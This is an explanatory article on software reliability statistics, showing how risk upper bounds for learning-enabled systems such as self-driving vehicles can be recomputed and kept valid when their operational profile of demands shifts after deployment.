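# Keeping a risk upper bound valid at run time when the use of a learning-enabled system changes

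## Risk estimates, operational profiles and upper bounds

A learning-enabled system has at least one component produced by machine learning. Examples include a vehicle whose cameras feed a neural network and a train that uses a learned component to detect obstacles on the track. Before such a system goes into service, its developers test it and use the results to estimate how often it is likely to fail and how much harm the failures would do. The operator then commits to keeping the risk below a limit. But the tests represent a particular mix of situations, and the mix the system encounters can change after release, for example when a vehicle tested for one city starts driving in another. Keeping a risk bound valid at run time means checking the original claim against how the system is actually used, and testing further where the old tests no longer suffice. Most of the tools for this come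 from software reliability engineering, which treats software failures statistically and is much older than learning-enabled systems.

### Demands, profiles and risk

*Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving vehicle, which is the running example here. One part of its software plans a short stretch of path as a series of points on the road, with a speed for each. About 200 times per kilometre, a lower layer combines that plan with the vehicle's current position, speed and orientation to compute a steering angle and a wheel speed. Each of these planning steps is a *demand*, an occasion on which the system must act correctly. For a nuclear reactor's protection system, a demand is an incident that should trigger a shutdown, and for an image classifier it is one image.

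The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn at random from its use. A program normally does the same thing every time it receives exactly the same input. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, attributes the element of chance to not knowing which inputs make the program fail or which inputs will come next. The same program can therefore have very different failure probabilities for users who give it different inputs.

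To keep track of this, testers divide the possible demands into disjoint groups, called *demand classes*. For the vehicle, one class might be gentle bends at moderate speed and another sharp turns from a standstill. The *operational profile* gives the probability of each class in actual use. In *The Operational Profile*, Musa (1996) traces the concept to his 1987 book with Iannino and Okumoto. They wanted to make tests as realistic as possible so that reliability measurements would reflect real use. Musa extended the concept to other purposes in a 1993 article. The *test profile* gives the share of tests in each class, and ideally it matches the operational profile.

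If class i makes up a share p_i of use and the system fails on a fraction q_i of the demands in that class, the overall probability of failure on demand is the weighted average

q = p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + … + p_m q_m.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that gets 5% of cats and 15% of dogs wrong. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, so the classifier's error rate on a randomly chosen German cat or dog is 9.3%. A tester who collected nine dogs for every cat would correctly measure an error rate of 14% on that sample.

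Failures also differ in how much they matter. *Severity* is a number for the harm that a failure does, and *risk per demand* is the probability of failure on demand multiplied by severity, summed over the hazards under consideration. Haensel and colleagues split the probability further, since most planning steps involve no hazard at all:

risk per demand = sum over hazards e of λ_e × q_e × ε_e.

Here λ_e is the probability that a demand brings hazard e, q_e is the probability that the system then fails, and ε_e is the severity. Their hazard is a tyre blowout. They assume at most one blowout in 16,278 kilometres, which at 200 planning steps per kilometre is one in about 3.3 million demands, and they set the severity to 1, so risk is the probability of an accident. If the vehicle mishandled one blowout in a thousand, the risk would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per planning step, or one accident in 16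 million kilometres. A single severity scale is convenient, but Strigini and Littlewood note that in some settings people refuse to convert deaths into money, and each kind of harm then needs its own requirement.

### Why claims about learned components concern frequencies

Statistical testing predates machine learning. Nobody can try every input of any but the most trivial program, and, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation*, a single bit among thousands may separate an input that works from one that fails. When ordinary software fails a test, however, a programmer can look for the faulty instruction and correct it, which fixes every input on which that fault caused a failure. Wiesbrock argues that learned components do not allow this. When a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the error cannot be traced to a line of code. The network's output depends on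 many parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows, and which an optimisation procedure adjusted to get as many training images right as possible. Some images will always come out wrong. Developers can retrain the network, but that produces a different network with errors of its own, and in some safety-critical fields, including nuclear power, assessors treat any changed program as a new one and restart the evaluation. A single wrong answer therefore does not make a learned component unacceptable, nor does it give developers an isolated defect to repair. They can instead defend a claim about how often the component errs over a stated mix of inputs.

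### What failure-free tests support

The arithmetic is simplest when no failures occur in testing. This is realistic for a complete system that guards against a rare hazard, but much less so for an image classifier.

Suppose the true probability of failure on demand is q and the testers run N independent tests, choosing them at random according to the operational profile. The chance that all N succeed is (1 − q)^N. A large q makes a clean record improbable, and a *confidence bound* turns this around. The tester picks a small error probability α, such as 5%, and looks for the value of q at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

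(1 − q)^N = α.

Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − q) = ln α. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, and therefore

q ≈ ln(1/α) / N.

The approximation is slightly conservative. Since ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0 and ln(1/0.01) is about 4.6, the bound is roughly 3/N at 95% confidence and 4.6/N at 99%. At a given confidence level, making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many tests.

The standard example is the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which shuts down the reactor when plant parameters such as temperature or pressure leave the safe range. Testers ran it through 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim that its probability of failure per demand is at most 0.001, according to Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016). If it passes all 5,000 tests,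 the upper bound on that probability is 0.0006 at 95% confidence and 0.0009 at 99%, both below 0.001. A system with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 would pass all 5,000 tests only 0.7% of the time. According to Strigini and Littlewood, most of the expense was in building a test rig with a good enough simulator of the reactor, and the statistical work added little.

These numbers depend on conditions that Bishop and Povyakalo take from the functional safety standard IEC 61508. The tests must follow the same distribution as the demands in operation and be independent of one another with respect to the causes of failure. There must be an adequate way to detect failures, and more than 100 tests must be run without any. Reactor protection suits these conditions unusually well. The software normally resets after every shutdown, so each test starts from the same state. The correct response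 is also easy to recognise, because every simulated incident should shut the reactor down.

Independence is harder to justify for the vehicle, because consecutive planning steps are only five metres apart and present the controller with nearly the same situation. Driving 25 kilometres, or 5,000 consecutive steps, is therefore equivalent to far fewer than 5,000 independent tests. For continuously running control software, Strigini and Littlewood say a long stretch of operation should often count as a single input. Haensel and colleagues assume independence but acknowledge that it might not always hold. Missed failures also weaken the result, but more predictably. If the checking software detects only 80% of failures, the same record of no detected failures supports a bound 1.25 times as high.

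A second route from the same tests leads to an estimate. The obvious one, failures divided by tests, is useless here, since it gives zero after any clean record, however short. *Laplace's rule* avoids this by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about q before testing. The rule uses the uniform prior, in which every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After N successes, the updated belief has density (N + 1)(1 − q)^N, and its average, the posterior mean, is

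estimated q = 1 / (2 + N).

With no tests, the estimate is one half. After 998 successes it is one in 1,000, and after the 5,000 demands of Sizewell B it is about one in 5,000. If r of the N tests fail, the estimate becomes (1 + r) / (2 + N).

### Three meanings of "upper bound"

The phrase "upper bound on risk" has at least three meanings in the literature. The first is a required limit on estimated risk, as when Haensel and colleagues insert Laplace's estimate into the risk formula and require the result to stay below a number UB, which they call the required upper bound. Because the result is an estimate, the true risk may be higher than both it and UB. The second meaning is a confidence bound, a value from a procedure that errs with at most a stated probability. The third is a stated degree of belief, for example a probability of 95% that the risk is below the limit, given the prior and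 the tests. The table applies all three to the probability of failure on demand, with a limit of 0.001 and no failures.

| Kind of figure | What it asserts | Failure-free tests needed for 0.001 | Value after 5,000 failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate by Laplace's rule | The average of the assessor's updated beliefs | 998 | 0.0002 |
| 95% confidence bound | A system worse than this would pass every test less than 5% of the time | 2,995 | 0.0006 |
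| 95% degree of belief, uniform prior | The probability is 95% that the true value is lower | 2,994 | 0.0006 |

If the "upper bound of 0.001" on the vehicle's failure probability is an estimate from 998 tests without a failure, there is a substantial chance that the true value is higher. Under the uniform prior, the assessor's own probability that it is higher is 37%. A vehicle with a failure probability of exactly 0.001 per demand would also pass all 998 tests 37% of the time. Somebody who hears only the phrase "upper bound" and takes it in the ordinary sense would therefore underestimate the chance that the limit is exceeded.

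The estimate is still useful for predicting failures across a fleet. It equals the probability, under the assessor's beliefs, that the next demand fails, so an operator can multiply it by the number of demands to get the expected number of failures. But the estimate is only as credible as the prior, and a uniform prior is more a convention than a finding about any particular vehicle.

Confidence bounds are appealing largely because they need no prior, but people often misread them. A 95% confidence bound means that a system that missed the limit would produce such a good record at most 5% of the time, not that this system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. Strigini and Littlewood illustrate the difference with two components, one small, simple and from a competent team, the other large and from a company notorious for poor quality. Equal numbers of failure-free tests give both the same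 bound at the same confidence, although anyone would want more evidence for the second. They also observe that a supplier can claim any bound after a handful of tests if the stated confidence is low enough. Ten successes, for example, support "below 0.001" with 1% confidence, so a bound means little without its confidence level.

A degree of belief does answer the question most people have in mind, which is how likely this system is to be good enough. With a uniform prior, 99% belief that the failure probability is within a limit of 0.001 requires 4,602 failure-free tests, while 99% classical confidence requires 4,603. If one test fails, the Bayesian requirement rises to 6,635 tests in total. Because the failure-free numbers are so close, it is easy to forget that the two statements mean different things. The results diverge as soon as the assessor has real prior knowledge, for instance that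 the supplier's earlier products were bad.

Strigini and Littlewood stress that 99% belief that the failure probability is below a limit of 0.001 falls well short of near-certainty. The remaining 1% covers every value from 0.001 up to 1. Someone who knows only the 99% figure, and not how the rest is distributed, cannot exclude an average failure probability of about 0.011, which is eleven times the limit. With the uniform prior, the tail is thin and the average is much lower, but the chance of a failure still grows with use. After 4,602 failure-free tests, the probability of at least one failure is about 1% over the next 46 demands, 10% over the next 500 and 18% over the next 1,000.

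## How a change of use weakens a tested bound

All the figures above assume that the mix of demands is the same in testing as in use. When the use changes, the overall failure probability can change even if the system does not, because the sum p_1 q_1 + … + p_m q_m depends on the shares p_i as well as the failure probabilities q_i. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, therefore argues that a reliability figure for a language model must be stated together with the users and conditions of use it covers.

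How much a change of use weakens an existing claim depends on what the assessor knows about each class. An assessor with good measurements of each q_i can correct the bound with simple arithmetic. But if the only evidence is a test record with no failures, a modest change can make the bound tens of times higher.

### Re-weighting measured failure rates

Wiesbrock imagines a customer who was promised 90% accuracy in Germany from the classifier that gets 5% of cats and 15% of dogs wrong. The customer hires two testers to check this, each with 1,000 images. The first collects 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The second collects 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86%, and would reject the system. The accuracy on the German mix is 90.7%, so the promise was true. Either tester could have found this by calculating the accuracy for cats and dogs separately and weighting the results by their shares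 in Germany, 4/7 and 3/7.

The same correction works on individual test results. If t_i is the share of tests in class i and p_i is the share of use in that class, each result in class i gets the weight p_i / t_i. Each of the first tester's dog tests therefore counts 4.3 times, and each cat test 0.63 times. Zhao notes that testers can deliberately run more tests on inputs where the system is likely to fail, then reweight the results.

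Re-weighting requires at least one test in every class that occurs in the new use, since no weight can make up for a class without tests. It also requires the failure rate within each class to stay the same. Wiesbrock recommends splitting classes until all samples in a class are about equally likely to fail, but concedes that nobody can do this systematically at realistic cost. The calculation can therefore fail to account for a change within a class.

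Re-weighting also makes the estimate less precise, which is why Wiesbrock warns that the significance levels need recalculating. The first tester's 100 dogs now account for three sevenths of the weight. The standard error of the re-weighted accuracy is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 images in the German proportions, so the result is only as precise as one from about 325 representative images.

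### The bound from failure-free tests

If a vehicle or a reactor protection system passes every test, the tests give no failure rates to re-weight, only limits on what those rates could be. Bishop and Povyakalo work out what those limits imply when the system is used differently from how it was tested.

Suppose the testers ran n_i tests in class i, N in total, and saw no failure. If the failure probabilities were q_1 to q_m, the chance of such a record would be

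(1 − q_1)^n_1 × (1 − q_2)^n_2 × … × (1 − q_m)^n_m.

The assessor collects every combination of failure probabilities for which this chance is at least α, for example 5%. If the true combination lies outside this *confidence set*, the testers got a clean record that had a probability below 5%. The largest value of p_1 q_1 + … + p_m q_m in the set is therefore an upper bound with 95% confidence. The set depends only on the tests, and the assessor uses the profile only to find the largest value, so the assessor can recompute the bound for each new profile without weakening the confidence level, as long as the system and the test record stay the same.

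A computer can find the maximum for any particular case, but there is no simple general formula for it. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace (1 − q_i)^n_i with exp(−n_i q_i), which is never smaller. The set grows a little and the bound errs on the safe side. After taking logarithms, the condition for belonging to the set is

n_1 q_1 + n_2 q_2 + … + n_m q_m ≤ ln(1/α), with every q_i between 0 and 1.

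To find the worst case, an assessor makes the overall failure probability as large as possible while keeping the sum of n_i q_i at or below ln(1/α), which is about 3.0 at 95% confidence. Raising q_i by a small amount adds n_i times that amount to the sum and p_i times that amount to the overall failure probability. The assessor therefore starts with class k, the one with the largest p_i / n_i, which has the fewest tests relative to its use. The assessor raises q_k until the sum reaches the limit. If q_k reaches 1 first, the class already fails on every demand, and the assessor moves on to the class with the next largest ratio.

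When class k has at least ln(1/α) tests, the budget runs out first, at q_k = ln(1/α) / n_k, and every other class stays at zero. The bound is then

bound = largest p_i / n_i × ln(1/α).

The condition n_k ≥ ln(1/α) is mild, requiring only three tests at 95% confidence and five at 99%. With fewer tests, the formula still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound is needlessly high because it allows class k a failure probability above 1.

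If the tests match the use, p_i / n_i is 1/N for every class and the formula gives the familiar 3.0/N. For any other profile, the bound is that figure multiplied by a *scale factor*

S = largest p_i / t_i,

the largest ratio of operational share to test share. The factor is the same at every confidence level. It takes no account of how common a class is, so a class that goes from 0.1% to 0.2% of use doubles the bound just as surely as one that goes from 10% to 20%. The danger is greatest where somebody has estimated a tiny share badly. If testers put a class at one demand in a million and its real share is higher by one in ten thousand, S is 101.

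Equivalently, a change of use that scales the bound by S leaves only N/S of the tests counting. These are all the tests in class k, plus as many from the other classes as the new mix allows. Miller and colleagues suggested discarding the surplus tests in 1992, when preparing data for a Bayesian analysis, but according to Bishop and Povyakalo they gave no formal justification. The derivation above justifies it for confidence bounds.

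### Six tests in a class that becomes common

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the effect with 3,000 failure-free tests across five classes of demand. The use matches the tests at first, but then a tenth of all demands moves from class 5 to class 3. In the self-driving vehicle, class 3 might be sharp turns from a standstill, which are rare on the roads it was tested for but common in a new city.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests and of old use | Share of new use | New share divided by test share |
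|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |

Before the change, the 95% bound on the probability of failure on demand is 3.0/3,000, or about 0.001. After the change, S is 51 and the formula gives a bound of 0.051. Solving the original problem numerically, without the exponential approximation, gives 0.040.

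A class that fails on 39.3% of its demands has a 5% probability (0.607⁶) of passing six tests in a row. Multiplying 0.393 by the new share of 0.102 gives the exact figure, 0.040. The approximation allows a failure probability of 50% in class 3, which overshoots by 27%. With 30 tests in the critical class, it would overshoot by only 5%.

So the six tests never ruled out a failure rate of 39% in class 3. This mattered little under the old profile, where such a rate would have added only 0.0008 to the overall failure probability. The bound rises because class 3 is now more common but still has only six tests. The vehicle has not changed, and if it handles class 3 well, its true failure probability may have hardly moved, but the operator has much less evidence for saying so. Under the approximation, about 59 of the 3,000 tests count for the new use, including all six from class 3 and about 24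 of the 1,500 from class 5. Extra tests in class 3 can restore most of the lost evidence.

If class 3 has no tests, the worst case is that every demand in it fails. The bound is then class 3's whole share of 0.102, plus about 0.001 for the other classes. The short formula does not work in this case because it would divide by zero.

An older formula gives a much more comfortable answer. Ehrenberger proposed in 2013 that the bound for a new profile should be

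ln(1/α) × (p_1²/n_1 + p_2²/n_2 + … + p_m²/n_m).

Bishop and Povyakalo report that this gives 0.00207 for the example, about a twentieth of the exact bound of 0.040. Their figure seems to omit the factor ln(1/α) and to leave class 5 at its old share. With that factor included and the new profile used throughout, the formula gives 0.0060, still less than a sixth of the exact bound.

Ehrenberger's sum is an average of the ratios p_i / n_i, weighted by the shares p_i, but a safe bound must use the largest ratio. The average equals the largest ratio only if the ratio is the same in every class that occurs in use. Suppose the system fails on 10% of demands in class 3 and never fails in the other classes. Its overall failure probability in the new use is then 0.0102, well above 0.0060. Yet it would pass all 3,000 tests 53% of the time, because only the six tests in class 3 could reveal the failures.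 The method's "95% bound" would therefore be below the true value in more than half of such cases, so the method does not provide 95% confidence.

### Rescaling by how often the code runs

For ordinary software, one can describe use by recording which parts of the program run and how often, as well as by grouping demands into classes, because a fault has no effect until the program executes it. Zhao cites Adams's study of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years of use. Such a fault may stop being negligible if a change of use makes its code run every day.

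In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) starts from his earlier theory of software whose developers fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure. A fault that causes failure with probability λ per test has probability λ(1 − λ)^T of staying hidden for T tests and then causing a failure on the next one. Faults with a large λ usually show up early and faults with a small λ rarely cause failures, so this probability is highest in between, near λ = 1/T. Its maximum is just under 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. A program that began with F faults therefore has a probability of at most F/(eT) of failing on the next test. For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, this bound is about 0.00044.

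To carry this bound over to a new profile, Bishop divides the program into segments, stretches of code that always run together. Let segment j have L_j of the program's L lines, and let it run x_j times per test on average and x'_j times per demand in the new use. The bound then changes by the factor

S = (1/L) × sum over segments j of L_j × x'_j / x_j.

This assumes that each fault sits in a single segment, that every line is equally likely to be faulty, that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its segment runs, and that the execution counts capture everything about the profile that matters. Bishop calls the proportionality assumption questionable, because a segment may run as often as before but with more of the values that make it fail.

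In the simplest example, a program has an opening segment and two branches, each ten lines long. If the tests send 99% of runs down one branch and the later use splits evenly, S is 17.2. If the tests split evenly and the later use is uneven, S is exactly 1, because the higher exposure in one branch cancels the lower exposure in the other. Bishop calls the even split a "fair" test profile. In general, a fair profile sends runs down each branch in proportion to the amount of code reachable only through it, and then no change of use alters the bound.

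Real programs rarely allow this. Loops run a varying number of times, several parts of a program call the same subroutine, and decisions depend on one another. For example, if one branch requires a value to be above 10 in half the tests and a later branch requires the same value to be above 20 in nine tenths of them, no set of tests can satisfy both. Bishop suggests using the calculation to find neglected code and to see how sensitive a bound is, but does not recommend giving up realistic testing for nearly fair testing.

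Bishop tried the theory on a program that reads instruments in a nuclear reactor and decides whether to shut it down. When the test inputs clustered around central values and the later inputs lay mostly at the extremes, S was 346. The central inputs never executed 6 of the 140 segments that could run. He also measured how often each of 12 known faults caused failures under the different kinds of input, and the resulting failure probabilities stayed within the rescaled bounds. The bounds are still averages over possible fault locations, and if there are few faults, they may all lie in the segment whose use grew most. Bishop and Povyakalo later put execution counts into their own formula instead, which uses the worst segment and needs no estimate of the number of faults.

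None of this carries over directly to a neural network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of the deep learning systems they tested, one randomly chosen input was enough to run 100% of the code. Inputs differ in the numbers that pass through the network. If every image runs every line equally often, x'_j / x_j is 1 for every j and Bishop's factor is 1 for any change of use. It would be 1 for the cat-and-dog classifier even if the customer stopped sending cats, although the error rate would then be 15%. The idea of a fair test profile doesn't help either, because every profile would count as fair. The assumption that each fault is in some line of code also fails.

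Code coverage can be adapted to neural networks by counting active neurons instead of executed lines. Pei and colleagues introduced *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold during testing. But code coverage is informative only if a system behaves similarly on inputs that run the same code, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that inputs altered to cause errors break this assumption in neural networks. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested several coverage measures on five transformer language models. Erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with mere noise. The measures usually reflected how varied a test set was, so they may help identify a narrow one, but they are too weakly related to failure to be used for rescaling a risk bound. Classes of input are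 therefore the more usable basis for learned components, although good classes are difficult to choose.

### The share of use that moved

There is also a much cruder bound, which needs neither the number of tests in each class nor any execution counts. Let p_i be the old shares and p'_i the new ones, and define the moved share as

d = ½ × (|p'_1 − p_1| + … + |p'_m − p_m|).

The factor ½ corrects for double counting, since any probability that one class gains is lost by others. Statisticians call d the *total variation distance*. The overall failure probability changes by the sum of (p'_i − p_i) q_i. In the worst case, the system always fails in classes that became more common and never fails in those that became less common, so the failure probability rises by at most d. The risk rises by at most d times the greatest possible severity.

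The result holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, and has been used in different fields. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on people who adapt their behaviour to a classifier, uses it to show that the best classifier for an assumed population has an expected loss on the real population at most 2d above the lowest possible. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. They derive a guaranteed minimum improvement for a fixed mix of user tasks, and subtract the accumulated total variation distance from it when the mix drifts.

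In the five-class example, the moved share d is 0.1, so the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.101, while the exact calculation gives 0.040. The exact bound is never worse than the old exact bound plus d, because it uses the tests as well as everything the cruder bound uses. The short formula can be worse if the critical class has only one or two tests. The moved share alone is of little use for strict limits. If an operator relies only on it and can tolerate a rise from 0.001 to 0.002, no more than one demand in a thousand can change class.

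Even modest knowledge of the separate classes helps a great deal. If a share of use moves from one class to another, the overall failure probability changes by that share times the difference between the classes' failure probabilities, which is often small. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the same weighted sum to three language models that read chemical hazard statements from a regulator's web pages and vote on the result. One class contains substances with a single hazard statement, and the other contains substances with several. When the single-statement class makes up 20% of use, the estimated failure probability ranges from 0.036 to 0.062, depending on the assessor's prior assumptions. If that class's share can vary between 5% and 35%, the width of the range grows from 0.0264 to 0.0382.

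Here a share of up to 0.15 moves between the two classes, but the top of the range rises by only about 0.005, because the highest estimates for the classes are 0.034 and 0.069. The absolute numbers deserve little weight, since the range consists of posterior means rather than confidence bounds and is based on repeated runs with just nine substances. But the contrast with the five-class example is fair, and it shows that a change of use is most damaging when it leads into a class the assessor knows almost nothing about.

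### When a change of use lowers the bound

A change of use can also make a system safer. If the customer sends the classifier only cats, the classifier's error rate drops from 9.3% to 5%. Whether a confidence bound drops as well depends on how the tests relate to the old use.

If the tests matched the old use, no change of use can lower Bishop and Povyakalo's bound. One combination in the confidence set gives every class the same failure probability, 1 − α^(1/N), which is the bound for matching profiles. An average of equal numbers is the same under any weights, so the largest value in the set cannot fall below 1 − α^(1/N).

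If the tests did not match the old use, the bound falls as the use becomes more like the tests. Suppose the vehicle had started in the second city, with 10.2% of its demands in class 3, and then moved to roads where that share is 0.2% and the other 10 percentage points are in class 5. The bound supported by the same 3,000 tests would fall from 0.040 to 0.001.

Bishop's factor averages over segments instead of taking the worst one, so it can drop below 1 even when the tests matched the old use. If the tests send 30% of runs down one of the two equal branches and 70% down the other, and all later runs take the second, the factor is 0.81. For the reactor program, the factor was 0.90 when the inputs changed from uniformly distributed in testing to near the centre, and the failure probability computed from the known faults also fell.

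An operator who wants to claim a tighter bound needs to know the small shares accurately. If class 3 in the example actually makes up 2% of demands rather than 0.2%, the tests support a bound of 0.008, eight times the figure the operator would claim.

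## Measuring the operational profile while the system runs

In the five-class example, the bound rose from 0.001 to 0.040 because a tenth of all demands moved into a class with six tests. An operator can respond to such a shift only after noticing it in the system's logs. Noticing it requires a rule for sorting logged demands into classes and enough recent demands to estimate how common each class now is.

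### Dividing demands into classes

Haensel and colleagues found the classes with a standard clustering algorithm, *k-means*. Their simulated vehicles drove more than 6,334 kilometres, and each planning step produced a record of the plan and the vehicle's state. The algorithm sorted these records into 200 groups. It starts with 200 provisional centres, assigns each record to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until the groups stop changing. After that, classifying a new planning step only requires comparing it with the 200 centres.

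Clustering takes little computation, but it groups records that look alike, and these may not be equally likely to cause a failure. If the records have no field for rain, a wet bend and a dry bend fall into the same class. The algorithm also assigns every new manoeuvre to the class with the nearest centre, without any warning when the manoeuvre is unlike anything seen before. Haensel and colleagues largely avoided this problem by clustering the records from both of their simulated cities together, but a real operator has no records from the second city before driving there.

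The alternative is to write rules over operating conditions. Wiesbrock does this for automatic trains with an *ontology*, a formal description of the objects that can occur in the operating environment, their properties and how they relate. It describes a stretch of track as a list of parts, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction, and a signal by its type, state and distance class. Each situation matches exactly one combination of these properties, which is its class. An auditor can interpret these classes, unlike cluster centres.

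There are soon too many combinations of properties to look up or count how often each occurs. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller only for the frequency of each individual property, which can come from sources such as weather statistics, and for the dependencies between properties. Suppose it is cold on 40% of journeys and snows on 5%. If cold and snow were independent, 2% of journeys would be cold with snow and 3% would be warm with snow. Adding the rule that it never snows in warm weather gives 5% cold with snow, 35% cold without snow and 60% warm without snow. For looser dependencies, such as temperature and time of day, the modeller specifies a curve and a noise level. An algorithm then searches for a joint distribution that stays close to the curve and keeps the individual frequencies.

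The result is an ontology with probabilities, which gives a profile before the system has logged any demands. The profile can be badly wrong if the modeller overlooks a dependency, so Wiesbrock suggests checking the frequencies and dependencies against empirical data. Operational logs could provide that data.

Whatever the method, the operator must be able to determine a demand's class from the input alone. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task. Their own two classes are based on the number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the language models are supposed to find, so the classes work for sorting tests with known answers but not for a log. For a log, Tunctürk and colleagues suggest substituting a feature visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

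### From logged demands to class shares

If m_k of M logged demands belong to class k, its estimated share is m_k/M. When another U demands arrive, u_k of them in class k, Haensel and colleagues simply add the counts:

new share = (m_k + u_k) / (M + U).

For a rare class, the typical relative error of this estimate is about 1/√m_k, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 sightings. If one demand in a million belongs to the class, 100 sightings take about 100 million planning steps, or 500,000 kilometres. A single vehicle driving 100 kilometres a day would need almost 14 years to cover that distance, while a fleet of 1,000 would need five days. This is why Haensel and colleagues send the data from all vehicles to one central profile. The actual distances and times are longer because consecutive planning steps are far from independent. Pooling also reduces this dependence, because steps from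 different vehicles usually have less in common than consecutive steps from the same one.

However, a pooled profile describes the average vehicle. If a tenth of the fleet moves to a city where class 3 makes up 10.2% of demands, and the rest stays in a city where it makes up 0.2%, the pooled share is 1.2%. This figure is right for predicting accidents across the fleet, but it understates the exposure of passengers in the new city by a factor of more than eight. Keeping separate counts for each city takes little effort and lets operators calculate both the fleet-wide and the per-city figures.

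The estimated shares need to be accurate in relative terms, because if no true share is more than 20% above its estimate, the true risk is at most 20% above the calculated one. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested errors of this size in a simulation with four classes of task and a true success rate of 0.586. A simple Bayesian model estimated 0.578 with the correct shares, and 0.574 after they changed the shares by up to 20% and rescaled them. This small difference is reassuring about moderate errors, but a share based on two observations can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

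### How quickly old data should fade

Cumulative counting is slow to reflect a move. Suppose the fleet has logged 1,000,000 demands in one city, then moves entirely to a second and logs 100,000 there. The second city has a weight of 100,000/1,100,000, or 9%, in the profile, although all use is now there. The estimated share of class 3 is therefore 1.1% instead of 10.2%. With the six tests of the earlier example, the short formula gives a bound of 0.0055 when it should give 0.051. Even after a million demands in the second city, its weight is only half.

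Haensel and colleagues leave the weighting of data by age to future work. The simplest method is a *sliding window*, which uses only the latest demands, say 100,000. Another method slightly reduces the weight of every old count each time a new demand arrives. With a reduction of one part in 50,000 per demand, the steady-state noise is about the same as for a window of 100,000. The table shows how much weight the second city has after the move, and the typical relative error for a class with a stable share of 0.2%.

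| Method | After 10,000 demands | After 50,000 | After 100,000 | After 300,000 | Typical error of a 0.2% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative counts | 1% | 5% | 9% | 23% | 2% |
| Window of 100,000 | 10% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Gradual down-weighting | 18% | 63% | 86% | 99.8% | 7% |

Down-weighting reacts faster at first, but data from the old city affects the estimate for longer. Both methods retain little information about rare classes. A class that makes up one demand in 100,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the window, whereas 1.1 million cumulative demands would contain about 11 examples.

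*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) quantifies this trade-off. With k classes and a window of r independent demands, noise adds an error of order √(k/r). Drift adds at most the largest distance between the current profile and any earlier profile in the window. Both errors are total variation distances, like the moved share d above. If the profile moves by at most Δ per demand, the best window is of order (k/Δ²)^(1/3) demands long. For 200 classes and a profile that moves by 0.1 over a million demands, this is about 270,000 demands, and noise and drift each add about 0.027.

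An operator rarely knows Δ in advance, so Mazzetto's algorithm tries windows of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It stops when a longer window gives a profile that differs from a shorter window's by more than noise can explain. With a probability chosen beforehand, the error is within a constant factor of the best achievable trade-off, apart from a small logarithmic term. The algorithm also allows classes to appear and disappear, which an earlier adaptive method did not.

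The algorithm evaluates the profile as a whole, so it can miss changes that matter for a strict risk limit. A class that grows from 0.1% to 0.2% of use can double the risk bound, but it changes the profile by only 0.001, which is too little to detect against noise of 0.027. A cautious operator can calculate both a long-run and a recent share for every class and use the larger one. The shares then add up to more than 1, which makes the risk bound conservative.

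### Carrying uncertainty about the shares into the bound

Even when the profile is steady, each class's share of demands is uncertain. A Bayesian assessor usually expresses prior beliefs about these shares as a *Dirichlet distribution*, which works like adding imaginary demands to the log. Laplace's uniform prior adds one imaginary demand to each class, so with 200 classes it adds 200, and splitting the classes further would add more.

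The *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1996, fixes only the total number s of imaginary demands and allows every possible division of them among the classes. If all of them fall outside class k, its estimated share is lowest, and if all fall inside, it is highest. The estimate therefore ranges

from m_k / (s + M) to (m_k + s) / (s + M).

According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley recommended a value of s between 1 and 2. With s = 2, if class 3 appears in 2 of 1,000 demands, the interval runs from 0.0020 to 0.0040, so the upper end is twice the observed share. If it appears in 200 of 100,000 demands, the interval runs from 0.00200 to 0.00202. Tunctürk and colleagues propose this interval for usage logs, but they had no log in their own case study and declared the profile instead.

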